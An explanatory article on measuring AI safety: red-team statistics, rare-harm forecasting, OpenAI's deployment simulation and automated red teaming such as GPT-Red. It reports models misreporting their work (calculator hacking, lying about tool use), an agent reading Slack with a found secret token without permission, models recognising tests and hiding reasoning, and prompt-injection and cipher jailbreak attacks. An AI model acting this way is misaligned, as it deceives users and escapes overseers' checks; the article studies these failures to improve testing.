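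Mistakes by the automatic judge may have inflated these figures. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would still have a 63% chance of counting a request to which the model never responded harmfully. But the same judge found harmful answers to only 17.9% of the requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so a uniform error rate of that size can't explain the results. The judge may still have made more mistakes on some models' answers than on others'.

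The researchers also had an AI model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways without trying to make them more effective. The estimated chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, it was about one in a million for a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for one rewording. Prompts from the same family can therefore be more informative than the design effect first suggests, so testers should measure the correlation between them instead of guessing it.

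### Skilled testers and positive controls

A human red team's prompts are not independent trials, because the testers adapt each one to the model's earlier answers. An expert may send a hundred prompts in an afternoon, and if the starting idea is poor, all hundred may miss a harmful behaviour for the same reason. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial needs a different tester, or an automated attacker restarted from a different random state, with nothing carried over from the first. By this standard, a company that reports "10,000 adversarial prompts, no failures" may have run only a handful of trials.

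One campaign can nevertheless provide as much evidence as thousands of benchmark prompts. Suppose that a team finds a certain fault in 90% of campaigns against models that have it, and reports it in 10% of campaigns against models whose risk is acceptable. If one campaign finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Someone who initially put the chance of the fault at 50% should now put it at 10%. According to Kaur, it would take about 4,400 fixed prompts to provide the same evidence if the harm rate in question were 1 in 1,000. These percentages are illustrative, and no published red team has shown that it performs this well.

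Organisers can measure how well a red team performs only if they have a positive control, a model known to have the fault. They could train a copy of the model to give the harmful answer under certain conditions, hand it to the testers without telling them which model it is, and record how often they find the fault. If the testers rarely find it in the control, their failure to find it in the real model is very little evidence that it is absent. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build suitable models but almost never report how often their procedures detect them.

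Finding a planted fault a few times does not establish a high detection rate. If a team finds the fault in all ten of its campaigns, its true detection rate q could still be as low as 74% (the one-sided 95% confidence bound, from q¹⁰ = 0.05).

The control also has to resemble the real danger. A fault that engineers planted may be easier to find than one that arose by accident in training. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If the real model hides a behaviour during tests and the control does not, the team's success with the control will make the clean result look more reliable than it is.

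Organisers also need to know the false-alarm rate, which is how often the team reports the fault in a model whose risk is acceptable. This is harder to measure because organisers first have to establish that the risk is acceptable. Where they can't, Kaur suggests assuming a cautious upper limit for the rate, which gives a lower limit for the value of the clean result.

### Why an attack success rate is not enough

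An attack success rate gives only one of the two numbers in such a calculation. Suppose another team, like the team above, succeeds in 90% of campaigns against models with the fault, but also succeeds in 85% of campaigns against acceptable ones. A single failure by this team to find the fault gives a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.15, or 0.67. Even five failed campaigns in a row are weaker evidence than one from the team that rarely raises false alarms. If a team succeeded equally often against safe and unsafe models, its results would not help anyone tell them apart.

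The number of tries behind each reported success can matter even more. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish success rates based on single tries from those based on the best of several answers. If a jailbreak works 2% of the time and researchers give it 50 tries per request, it will succeed at least once for about 64% of the requests. A second method that gets one try per request and works 40% of the time would look worse in a table that left out the number of tries, though it is twenty times as effective per try.

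A precise rate is useless if success is poorly defined. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this by imagining a test that counts an answer as unsafe whenever it contains the word "hibiscus". Testers could measure this rate perfectly and learn nothing about safety. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) separates choices about attempts and aggregation from the accuracy of the judge, and examines how those choices change the conclusions drawn from a single benchmark.

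### One harmful output in a million

A harm rate too low for a test to detect may still matter after release. At a rate of one harmful output per million conversations, 100 million conversations would produce about 100 harmful outputs. By the rule of three, testers would need to run three million independent prompts without a harmful output to rule out a rate higher than one in a million.

Whether 100 harmful outputs are acceptable depends on the harm. A company might reasonably release a chatbot that insults 100 people in 100 million conversations, but not one that gives 100 people a workable plan for a biological attack. The average also doesn't show who receives these outputs. The risk is greater if most of them go to people who were looking for them than if they go to people who ignore them.

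Testers can learn something about rare harms from prompts that produced none. An ordinary test records only whether each answer was harmful, so a prompt that produces harm once in 1,000 tries usually looks the same as one that never would. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Anthropic, instead estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces a harmful answer. It then uses the riskiest prompts in a small test to predict what will happen with many more prompts.

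One of their forecasts is of the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among all the prompts that users will send. Another is the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n prompts produces the behaviour when the model answers each once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the elicitation probability of the first prompt, p₂ that of the second, and so on. If 100,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the aggregate risk is 63%, but testing any one of them would almost certainly produce a harmless answer.

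### A line through the ten highest scores

The forecasting method has five steps:

1. Take a test set of prompts from the same source as the prompts expected after release, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises and spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Rank the prompts by score. For each of the ten highest, work out the share S of prompts that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 prompts, this is about 1 in 1,000 for the top prompt and 1 in 100 for the tenth.
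4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, ln S = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to the rarity of interest, such as 1 in 100,000, read off the score and convert it back to a probability.

Suppose the highest score among 1,000 prompts is −2.0, the tenth-highest is −2.5, and the scores between them lie on a line that rises by 0.5 each time the prompts become ten times rarer. The highest score corresponds to an elicitation probability of about 0.06%, so testers who sampled one answer per prompt would very probably see nothing harmful. On the same line, the worst prompt in 100,000 should score about −1.0, which corresponds to an elicitation probability of 6.6%. Anyone who came across that prompt could easily reproduce a fault that the test would probably miss.

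The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record floods and similar events. The highest values from many distributions tend to follow one of three patterns. In one, the Gumbel distribution, ln S falls along a nearly straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues offer a reason to expect this pattern from language models, based on an analogy with how models improve during training. The main support for it, though, is how well the forecasts worked.

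To forecast aggregate risk, they simulate a large set of prompts. They draw most of the elicitation probabilities from those seen in the test and the rare, high ones from the line.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each, designed to get information about making or handling it. The researchers then used responses to a small set of these queries to forecast how four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions) would respond to large sets.

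Misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all the settings for worst-query risk, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

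A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by much more. The average error for worst-query risk was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method is therefore more useful to developers as a warning that a rare harm is likely to appear than as an estimate of how likely it is.

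Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence containing the dangerous information, which the researchers could calculate without sampling any answers. A model can give the same information in many other words, so this probability is only a substitute for the real risk. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, though they covered at most 10,000 queries. When the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set, the method predicted the rise above 50% in 75% of cases.

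Jones and colleagues also tested the method on misbehaviour. They generated about 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude different jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting a shutdown. The forecasts for individual questions were accurate, with an average error of 0.06 orders of magnitude, and were too low about 24% of the time. But the researchers acknowledge that choosing an answer from a list is very different from taking the action.

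### Later tests of the method

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecasts on 85,601 English prompts labelled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, they calculated the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

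For every model, the method's forecasts from 44 prompts underestimated the worst case at one or more deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecasts did worst, the typical underestimate ranged from a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model. This factor did not steadily rise or fall with model size.

The test was harsh in some ways. Jones and colleagues never used fewer than 100 prompts, and a line fitted to the top ten of 44 prompts describes nearly a quarter of them instead of the extreme tail. Reporting each model's worst deployment size also selects the largest errors. The first word of an answer is weak evidence of how harmful the whole answer is. On other measures, Schwarzer and Niekum found errors in the opposite direction. When they used 5,000 prompts to forecast for 50,000, the forecasts were too high on average for four of the five measures, including answer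 length and an automatic toxicity score.

The researchers' explanation for the underestimates matters more than the exact factors. A line fitted to common kinds of prompt can't predict the effect of a rare kind that the test set lacks, even if it fits the test prompts perfectly. They built an artificial example in which a model had to keep a password secret and 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a set of 891 has a 6% chance.

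Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In the password example, further training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. They trained models of at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far smaller than the leading commercial models. They also warn that a model trained to improve a particular risk score may do so without becoming safer.

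Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer using fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then sample from this altered version. To correct for the change, they weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered version. If the altered version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a given answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a harmful answer. This technique, called importance sampling, let them estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's internal workings, so an outside tester who can only send prompts can't use it.

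The researchers also used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test. They split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both sets, and the larger set was only a little over twice the size of the smaller one.

### Attackers choose their prompts

All of these calculations assume that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts people will send. A model's harm rate depends on the prompts it receives, and a low rate on one set of prompts puts no limit on the rate for another. For example, a model might refuse every dangerous request in plain English but comply with the same requests in a particular cipher. A test with no prompts in that cipher will find nothing, whether it has 500 prompts or 500 million. An attacker who knows about the weakness can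 use only the cipher and succeed every time.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they assume attackers do not adapt, test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and the later set is at most 1,000 times larger. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even a very small difference between two distributions of prompts can produce an arbitrarily large gap between their worst cases if the deployment is big enough. In their password example, the typical error grew from less than two orders of magnitude to nearly four when they drew the test prompts only from the mildest family and the later prompts from the others.

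Automated red teaming avoids this problem by searching for the attacker's prompts. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that this finds severe failures but can't show how common they are, because the search moves towards prompts that work. Their method both searches for failures and measures how common they are. It starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme responses, looks for similar prompts with responses at least as extreme, and repeats. If one in ten of the prompts at each stage passes a stricter threshold, a failure that passes the fourth threshold has a probability of 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

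Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 prompts to estimate how often models would write extremely long answers. But they generated the prompts by a mathematical procedure, and the estimates varied substantially when they changed the procedure. They describe their results as controlled comparisons between models, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. They studied only excessive length and repetition, which a program can score without judging whether the content is dangerous.

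The objection defeats any claim that a clean benchmark result sets a limit on what attackers can obtain. It is weaker against estimates of how often ordinary users will encounter a harm, because their past behaviour is a reasonable guide to their future behaviour. A developer can take test prompts from real past conversations, as deployment simulation does. For attackers, it is more useful to ask how much effort success requires. Several independent campaigns by skilled testers, backed by a positive control, can give a rough answer for attackers with similar skills, time and access, but they can't rule out that somebody will discover a better technique.

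### How far benchmarks are from real queries

To measure how closely two public benchmarks resemble ordinary use, Kaur compared the 520 prompts in AdvBench and the 400 in HarmBench with 9,089 real opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur calculated similarity both from the words the prompts share and from a neural network's representation of their meaning.

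Kaur found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages, in both wording and meaning. The average similarity in wording was 0.18 within the benchmarks and 0.057 between the benchmarks and the real messages. For meaning, the averages were 0.19 and 0.055. The two benchmarks cover a narrow range of text, so a clean result on them is poor evidence about everyday conversations.

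This is hardly surprising, since people wrote the benchmarks to imitate attackers and most users are not attacking anything. The real messages also cover many subjects, which lowers their similarity to any collection with a single theme. On another measure, which compares whole collections, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real messages. Kaur takes this as a sign that the two benchmarks do not share a common picture of real use. But if the measure places two lists of harmful requests about as far from each other as from everyday chat, it may not capture the differences that matter for safety.

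The comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack prompts that could be used to check this, and thinks building one is a higher priority than enlarging the existing benchmarks. Developers could contribute attempts they have detected on their own services, but the collection would then omit the attacks they missed.

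## Replaying real conversations through a model before release

Developers can take test prompts from real conversations with their earlier models, which makes the prompts closer to everyday use than a benchmark's. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this in a deployment simulation. The company takes past conversations, has an unreleased model write the next answer in each, and counts how many of the new answers are harmful.

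The method addresses two faults of ordinary tests. Testers usually choose prompts for their difficulty, so the results do not show how often a harm will occur in use. The model may also recognise the test and behave differently.

### When a model recognises a test

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, has already influenced the results of some tests.

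Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. An automatic monitor searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that someone was testing its behaviour. A second monitor looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how graders or overseers will judge an answer.

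| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Awareness stated in the reasoning | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against instructions) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

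The first column shows only that the model can spot a test when asked, often from obvious cues such as exam-style questions. The other two columns are more relevant, but their results vary a lot between tests. One sabotage test supplied about 6,000 of the roughly 10,000 scheming samples, and the model stated its awareness in 44% of that test's samples. In eight of the other 14 scheming tests, it never did.

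In some tests, the output of newer models more often includes statements that the model is being tested. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing organisation Apollo Research found such statements in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest reasoning setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in these tests were not substantial evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

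### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose that somebody asked GPT-5.2 for help with a household budget, and in their fourth message asked what they would spend on electricity in a year. OpenAI could use this conversation to test GPT-5.4 as follows:

1. Sample: the team draws user messages at random from recent conversations. If it draws the fourth message here, it keeps the conversation up to that point and deletes everything after it.
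2. Regenerate: GPT-5.4 writes the next answer, using software and tools that resemble those in the product.
3. Audit: an automated system reads the new answers and looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Freeze: the team adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grading instructions for each and counts the cases. If the grader flags 20 answers in 100,000, that rate is the forecast.
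5. Check: after release, the team grades GPT-5.4's real answers by the same instructions and compares the rates with the forecasts.

The last step makes the method unusually accountable. Most red-teaming reports contain no prediction that later events could prove wrong.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They studied only the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. For GPT-5.4, they forecast how often 20 kinds of behaviour would occur. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine involved dishonesty, such as inventing facts or lying about the use of a tool. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers. OpenAI already uses the method in its releases, and its system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 include estimates of this kind.

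### Which harms would become more common

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know which harms will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test for this, a set of difficult prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. They compared the two on nine kinds of harmful content across three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in seven.

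The simulation's lead over the difficult prompts depends heavily on extremist content. None of the models produced any in response to the difficult prompts, so those prompts predicted no change in all three releases, and Williams and colleagues counted this as wrong each time. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. The extremism results still count in the simulation's favour, because it detected changes that the difficult prompts missed. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine times, so neither did much better than a coin toss.

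Only four of the 13 large changes came from GPT-5.4. The researchers predicted the other nine when the real rates were already available.

The simulation also forecasts rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the observed rate. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 15.9 cases of help with violent wrongdoing per 100,000 answers, which matched the observed rate. For help with non-violent crime, the simulation forecast 12.0 and the difficult prompts forecast 0.7, while the observed rate was 11.4.

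### A simpler forecast did as well

Williams and colleagues had preregistered three hypotheses, meaning that they published their predictions and scoring rules before looking at the results. The first was that the simulation would beat a forecast that costs nothing, namely that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. They scored each forecast rate p with

−(K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)) / N,

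where N is the number of real answers examined and K the number that the grader flagged. A lower score means that the forecast made the observed count less surprising.

The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the result did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). The average depended mainly on three categories. The simulation forecast that lying about tools would rise from 65.0 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 198.2 for GPT-5.4, very close to the observed rate of 206.8. It forecast that invented facts would fall from 267.7 to 127.2, but the rate rose to 322.3. Its forecast for the third category, a kind of misbehaviour called calculator hacking, was far too low.

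The simulation came closer to the real rate than the assumption of no change did in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. Developers cannot know before release which rates will change that much, so they cannot choose to use only the forecasts for those categories. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% success rate (12 out of 13) but not the failed comparison.

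The no-change forecast has a weakness too, since it can never predict a new fault or a sudden increase. A developer could reasonably start with this forecast and depart from it only if the simulation provides strong evidence of a change.

The evidence is suggestive for the second hypothesis, that the simulation would forecast rates better than the difficult prompts. The simulation scored better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues had revised their forecasts in April 2026, after GPT-5.4's release though before they looked at the outcomes. The forecasts they registered before release did not beat the difficult prompts by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.13). After seeing the outcomes, they also corrected two errors that had favoured the simulation, and they state that the final result should not count as confirmation. Because they disclosed all of this,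 their favourable findings are easier to trust.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser to do a calculation and then behaved as though it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers intended.

A red team could easily have missed this behaviour. Nobody had reason to write a prompt for it, and a tester who read only the final answer might have seen a correct sum, because the evidence is in the record of the model's browser use. In a replay, the new model receives thousands of ordinary questions that involve arithmetic, so the behaviour can appear even though the older model never showed it in the original conversations. An automated auditor that reads the tool calls can then notice the mismatch between what the model did and what it implied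 to the user.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a similar search of real conversations, in which AI judges explain what went wrong and then group similar cases. Grouping helps distinguish a recurring behaviour, such as dozens of odd uses of a browser, from a single slip.

Williams and colleagues report that their audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. However, they ran it after the release, when OpenAI already knew about the behaviour. Calculator hacking was also the most common misbehaviour in any of the releases studied, so the audit has passed one fairly easy test on a known problem.

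The third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT at a rate of about 1 in 35,000 or more, and the audit of some 700,000 real conversations found none. A fault at that rate would appear about 20 times in a sample of that size. The researchers assumed that the audit would detect any fault that appeared at least ten times. This is a strong assumption after one successful detection, so the result is encouraging but doesn't rule out a subtler fault.

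Calculator hacking was easier to find than to forecast. GPT-5.2 did it 11.0 times per 100,000 answers. The simulation predicted that the rate would drop to 1.7 with GPT-5.4, but it more than tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A developer who relied on the forecast would have wrongly believed that the problem was nearly solved.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference came from the simulated environment. That difference accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated answers differently from the product, and they say they have since fixed this. The diagnosis is convincing, but a new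 set of forecasts is needed to show whether the fix worked.

### Agents and imitated tools

An agent can edit files, send messages or delete data, which makes its work much harder to replay. The files and services it used have often changed by the time of the test. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have a second model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A judge then had to pick the real session from a pair in which the other was simulated. Without these resources, the simulated session fooled the judge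 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, about as often as if the judge were guessing.

OpenAI used the method to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 internal Codex tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's sessions (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) for serious misbehaviour. In one of Astra's flagged sessions, an employee had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret access token in a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking for permission.

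The models showed more awareness of being tested in this simulation than the earlier results for chat might suggest. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of sessions and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from several models, so part of the gap may reflect differences between models. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is reasonable evidence that Astra's advantage is real, but excluding those tasks can't account for awareness that a model doesn't voice.

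### Public conversations for outside testers

Outside researchers can't see a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 63.9% of the time.

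In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), replaying the old conversations even produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at about the same rate as in real use. But forecast errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents as for the rest, probably because about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages.

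Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models also appeared in results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings of those 11 were almost identical. The researchers do not know whether the WildChat prompts reveal tendencies that also matter in dangerous situations or Petri's scores mostly reflect ordinary faults such as overconfidence. They acknowledge that their judge, an OpenAI model, may have favoured OpenAI's models.

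Replaying real conversations gives outsiders a cheap way to roughly estimate harmful behaviour in ordinary chat. But only a company with private data can check how accurate the estimates are, and the checks published so far cover only OpenAI's models.

### What a replay leaves out

The 1.3 million conversations came only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts, Codex, conversations with attached files and everything sent through the API. Serious misuse is likely in some of these. For example, the sample would not include scam messages that a fraudster generated through the API, or an attack hidden in an attached document.

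OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and then correcting the estimates for the oversampling. That could help with rare accidents, but deliberate attackers adapt each message to the model's last answer, while a replay contains only the messages that people wrote in response to the older model.

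Old conversations contain hardly any requests that depend on a new tool, so replaying them hardly tests new uses. People's habits also change without a new release. In OpenAI's data, the rates for a single model often varied more from week to week than between one model and the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. Replaying the most recent conversations should reduce the problem, but they won't include requests that nobody has made yet.

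The simulation also generates only one new answer per conversation. In preliminary experiments, longer simulations did not noticeably improve the forecasts. A fault that builds up over many of the new model's own answers could still go undetected, because the earlier answers in each conversation come from the old model.

Finally, the forecast can include only harms that the grader detects. If the grader misses a kind of harm both before and after release, the forecast will match the observed rate, and the method will look accurate despite the omission. Some graders also rely on the model's chain of thought to detect dishonesty. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there, so future forecasts could be too low.

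One of Sheahan's examples shows how easily a grader could miss a scam. A user asked ChatGPT to rewrite a message begging another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance fraud. ChatGPT had earlier cautioned against asking for money, but it wrote the message. The AI judges were looking for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and they picked out this one because they mistook the pleas in the message for the user's own distress. Sheahan calls it "a fortunate catch". In another case, ChatGPT wrote spreadsheet code that deleted a user's data, and the fault became apparent only when the user complained. A simulation produces no such complaints, because no user reads the regenerated answer.

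### What each method is good for

Deployment simulation is better for estimating how often ordinary users will encounter a known fault, and for noticing a common fault that nobody thought to test for. If the auditor had recognised flattery as a problem, the method would probably have been useful before the release of the flattering GPT-4o update, because the flattery was frequent and appeared in everyday conversations. It also gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested, at least in chat.

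Red teaming is better than replay for finding out what a determined person can get from a model, how a new tool might go wrong, and whether the model could give a rare but disastrous answer. This is because red teamers can invent situations that haven't yet come up in real conversations.

The two methods can give very different impressions of the same model. The observed rate of 11.4 per 100,000 for help with non-violent crime depends on how often people ask for such help and how often GPT-5.4 agrees. A model that wrote a scam email for everyone who asked could still have a low rate if few people asked. Ovadya's first-try successes in 2023 are therefore compatible with a very low rate in ordinary use. He also obtained conspiracy propaganda, which none of the 20 categories covers unless it counts as extremism, hate or something else on the list.

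## Automated red teaming

A human red teamer can write and read only so many prompts in a day. Ganguli and colleagues needed 324 people to collect 38,961 attacks in 2022. In the same year, a language model at DeepMind wrote 500,000 test questions for a chatbot. Automation allows more attempts, but whether it also finds harms that a small team would miss depends on the goals people give the attacking program and on how well an automatic judge identifies successful attacks.

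### The basic loop

Automated red teaming usually repeats four steps:

1. Propose: an attacking model writes a prompt intended to produce harmful output.
2. Observe: the target model answers.
3. Score: a judge, which may be another model or a simple program, decides whether the attack succeeded.
4. Revise: the attacking model changes the prompt in light of the score, or further training makes it more likely to write prompts like the successful ones.

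Automated red teaming goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, in which Perez and colleagues tested a chatbot based on DeepMind's language model Gopher. They prompted another copy of Gopher with the start of a list of questions to ask someone, and generated 500,000 different questions this way. The chatbot answered them all, and a classifier judged 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) offensive.

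This first version left out the last step, which was to reward the attacking model for drawing offensive answers. When the researchers added it, the share of answers that were offensive rose to over 40%. But 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because the training had reinforced a successful question about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Much of the improvement probably came from variations on that question. With a stronger penalty for departing from its original way of writing, the attacking model produced questions that were roughly as varied and effective as the ones paid human testers had written for an earlier study.

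The human testers also wrote offensive questions more often than the model did (36% of their questions, compared with at most 19% of the model's). Perez and colleagues concluded that the two methods complement each other. This seems right, since a chatbot that insults a polite user has a different fault from one that responds to abuse with abuse.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attacking model that applies this loop to prompt injection on a much larger scale (*GPT-Red*, 2026). In the technical paper that followed, also titled *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report that they started from GPT-5.5 and used roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the same stage of training its recent products. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use.

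Each exercise began with an ordinary task for an AI agent, such as summarising a user's email. The researchers fixed several things in advance:

- The material GPT-Red could change, such as the body of one email or part of one web page.
- What it knew, which was typically the user's latest message and the original text of the item it would alter.
- Its goal, such as making the agent send simulated private data to an outside address.
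- The test for deciding whether it had reached that goal.

GPT-Red could try attacks on the defending model, see what it did and revise them, but only the final attack counted. GPT-Red earned a reward if that attack achieved the goal and passed automatic checks, which rejected attacks that broke the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider could not reach. The defending model earned a reward if it resisted the attack and finished the user's task. The second condition matters because an agent that refused to open any email would be safe from injections but useless.

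OpenAI trained the attacker, GPT-Red, at the same time as the defenders, a method called self-play. Once a defender had learned to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red had to find another to keep earning rewards. OpenAI also included some jailbreaks. A judge scored these by how close the defender's answer came to the most harmful possible answer. The researchers rejected attacks that already contained the harmful material and only asked for a translation, because the answer would give the user little new information.

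### People against machines

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red teamers by recreating a public prompt injection competition from 2025. GPT-Red had not trained on the competition's scenarios. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers.

Some of this lead comes from practising on the target. In the same test, GPT-5.5 without the special training did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without trying it out. When it could query GPT-5.1 first, it did considerably better than the people, though not as well as GPT-Red.

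The figure for people is hard to interpret. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) warns that open competitions attract beginners as well as experts, so an average over all contestants can understate what a skilled tester could do. Programs also often make many times more attempts than people do, and the cost per attempt differs. Wallace and colleagues concede in a footnote that GPT-Red is not universally better than people, who may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it missed.

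OpenAI also set GPT-Red against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This is good evidence that its attacks can work outside a laboratory test, although people chose all three goals for it.

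A large comparison from outside the model developers also favours automation, though by a smaller margin. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a site where the security firm Dreadnode sets puzzles such as extracting protected information from a model. Users who automated at least part of their work on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. On some puzzles that needed creative reasoning, successful users who worked by hand were about five times as fast as those who used automation.

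Users chose their own methods, so those who automated may have been more skilled or more persistent. The labelling rules add to this problem. The researchers first counted any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual, so somebody who gave up after three tries lowered the manual success rate. More than half of the automated cases also included manual work. The study is reasonable evidence that automation helps, but the real effect of automation could be well above or below the 22 percentage point difference.

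### A model tested by its own sparring partner

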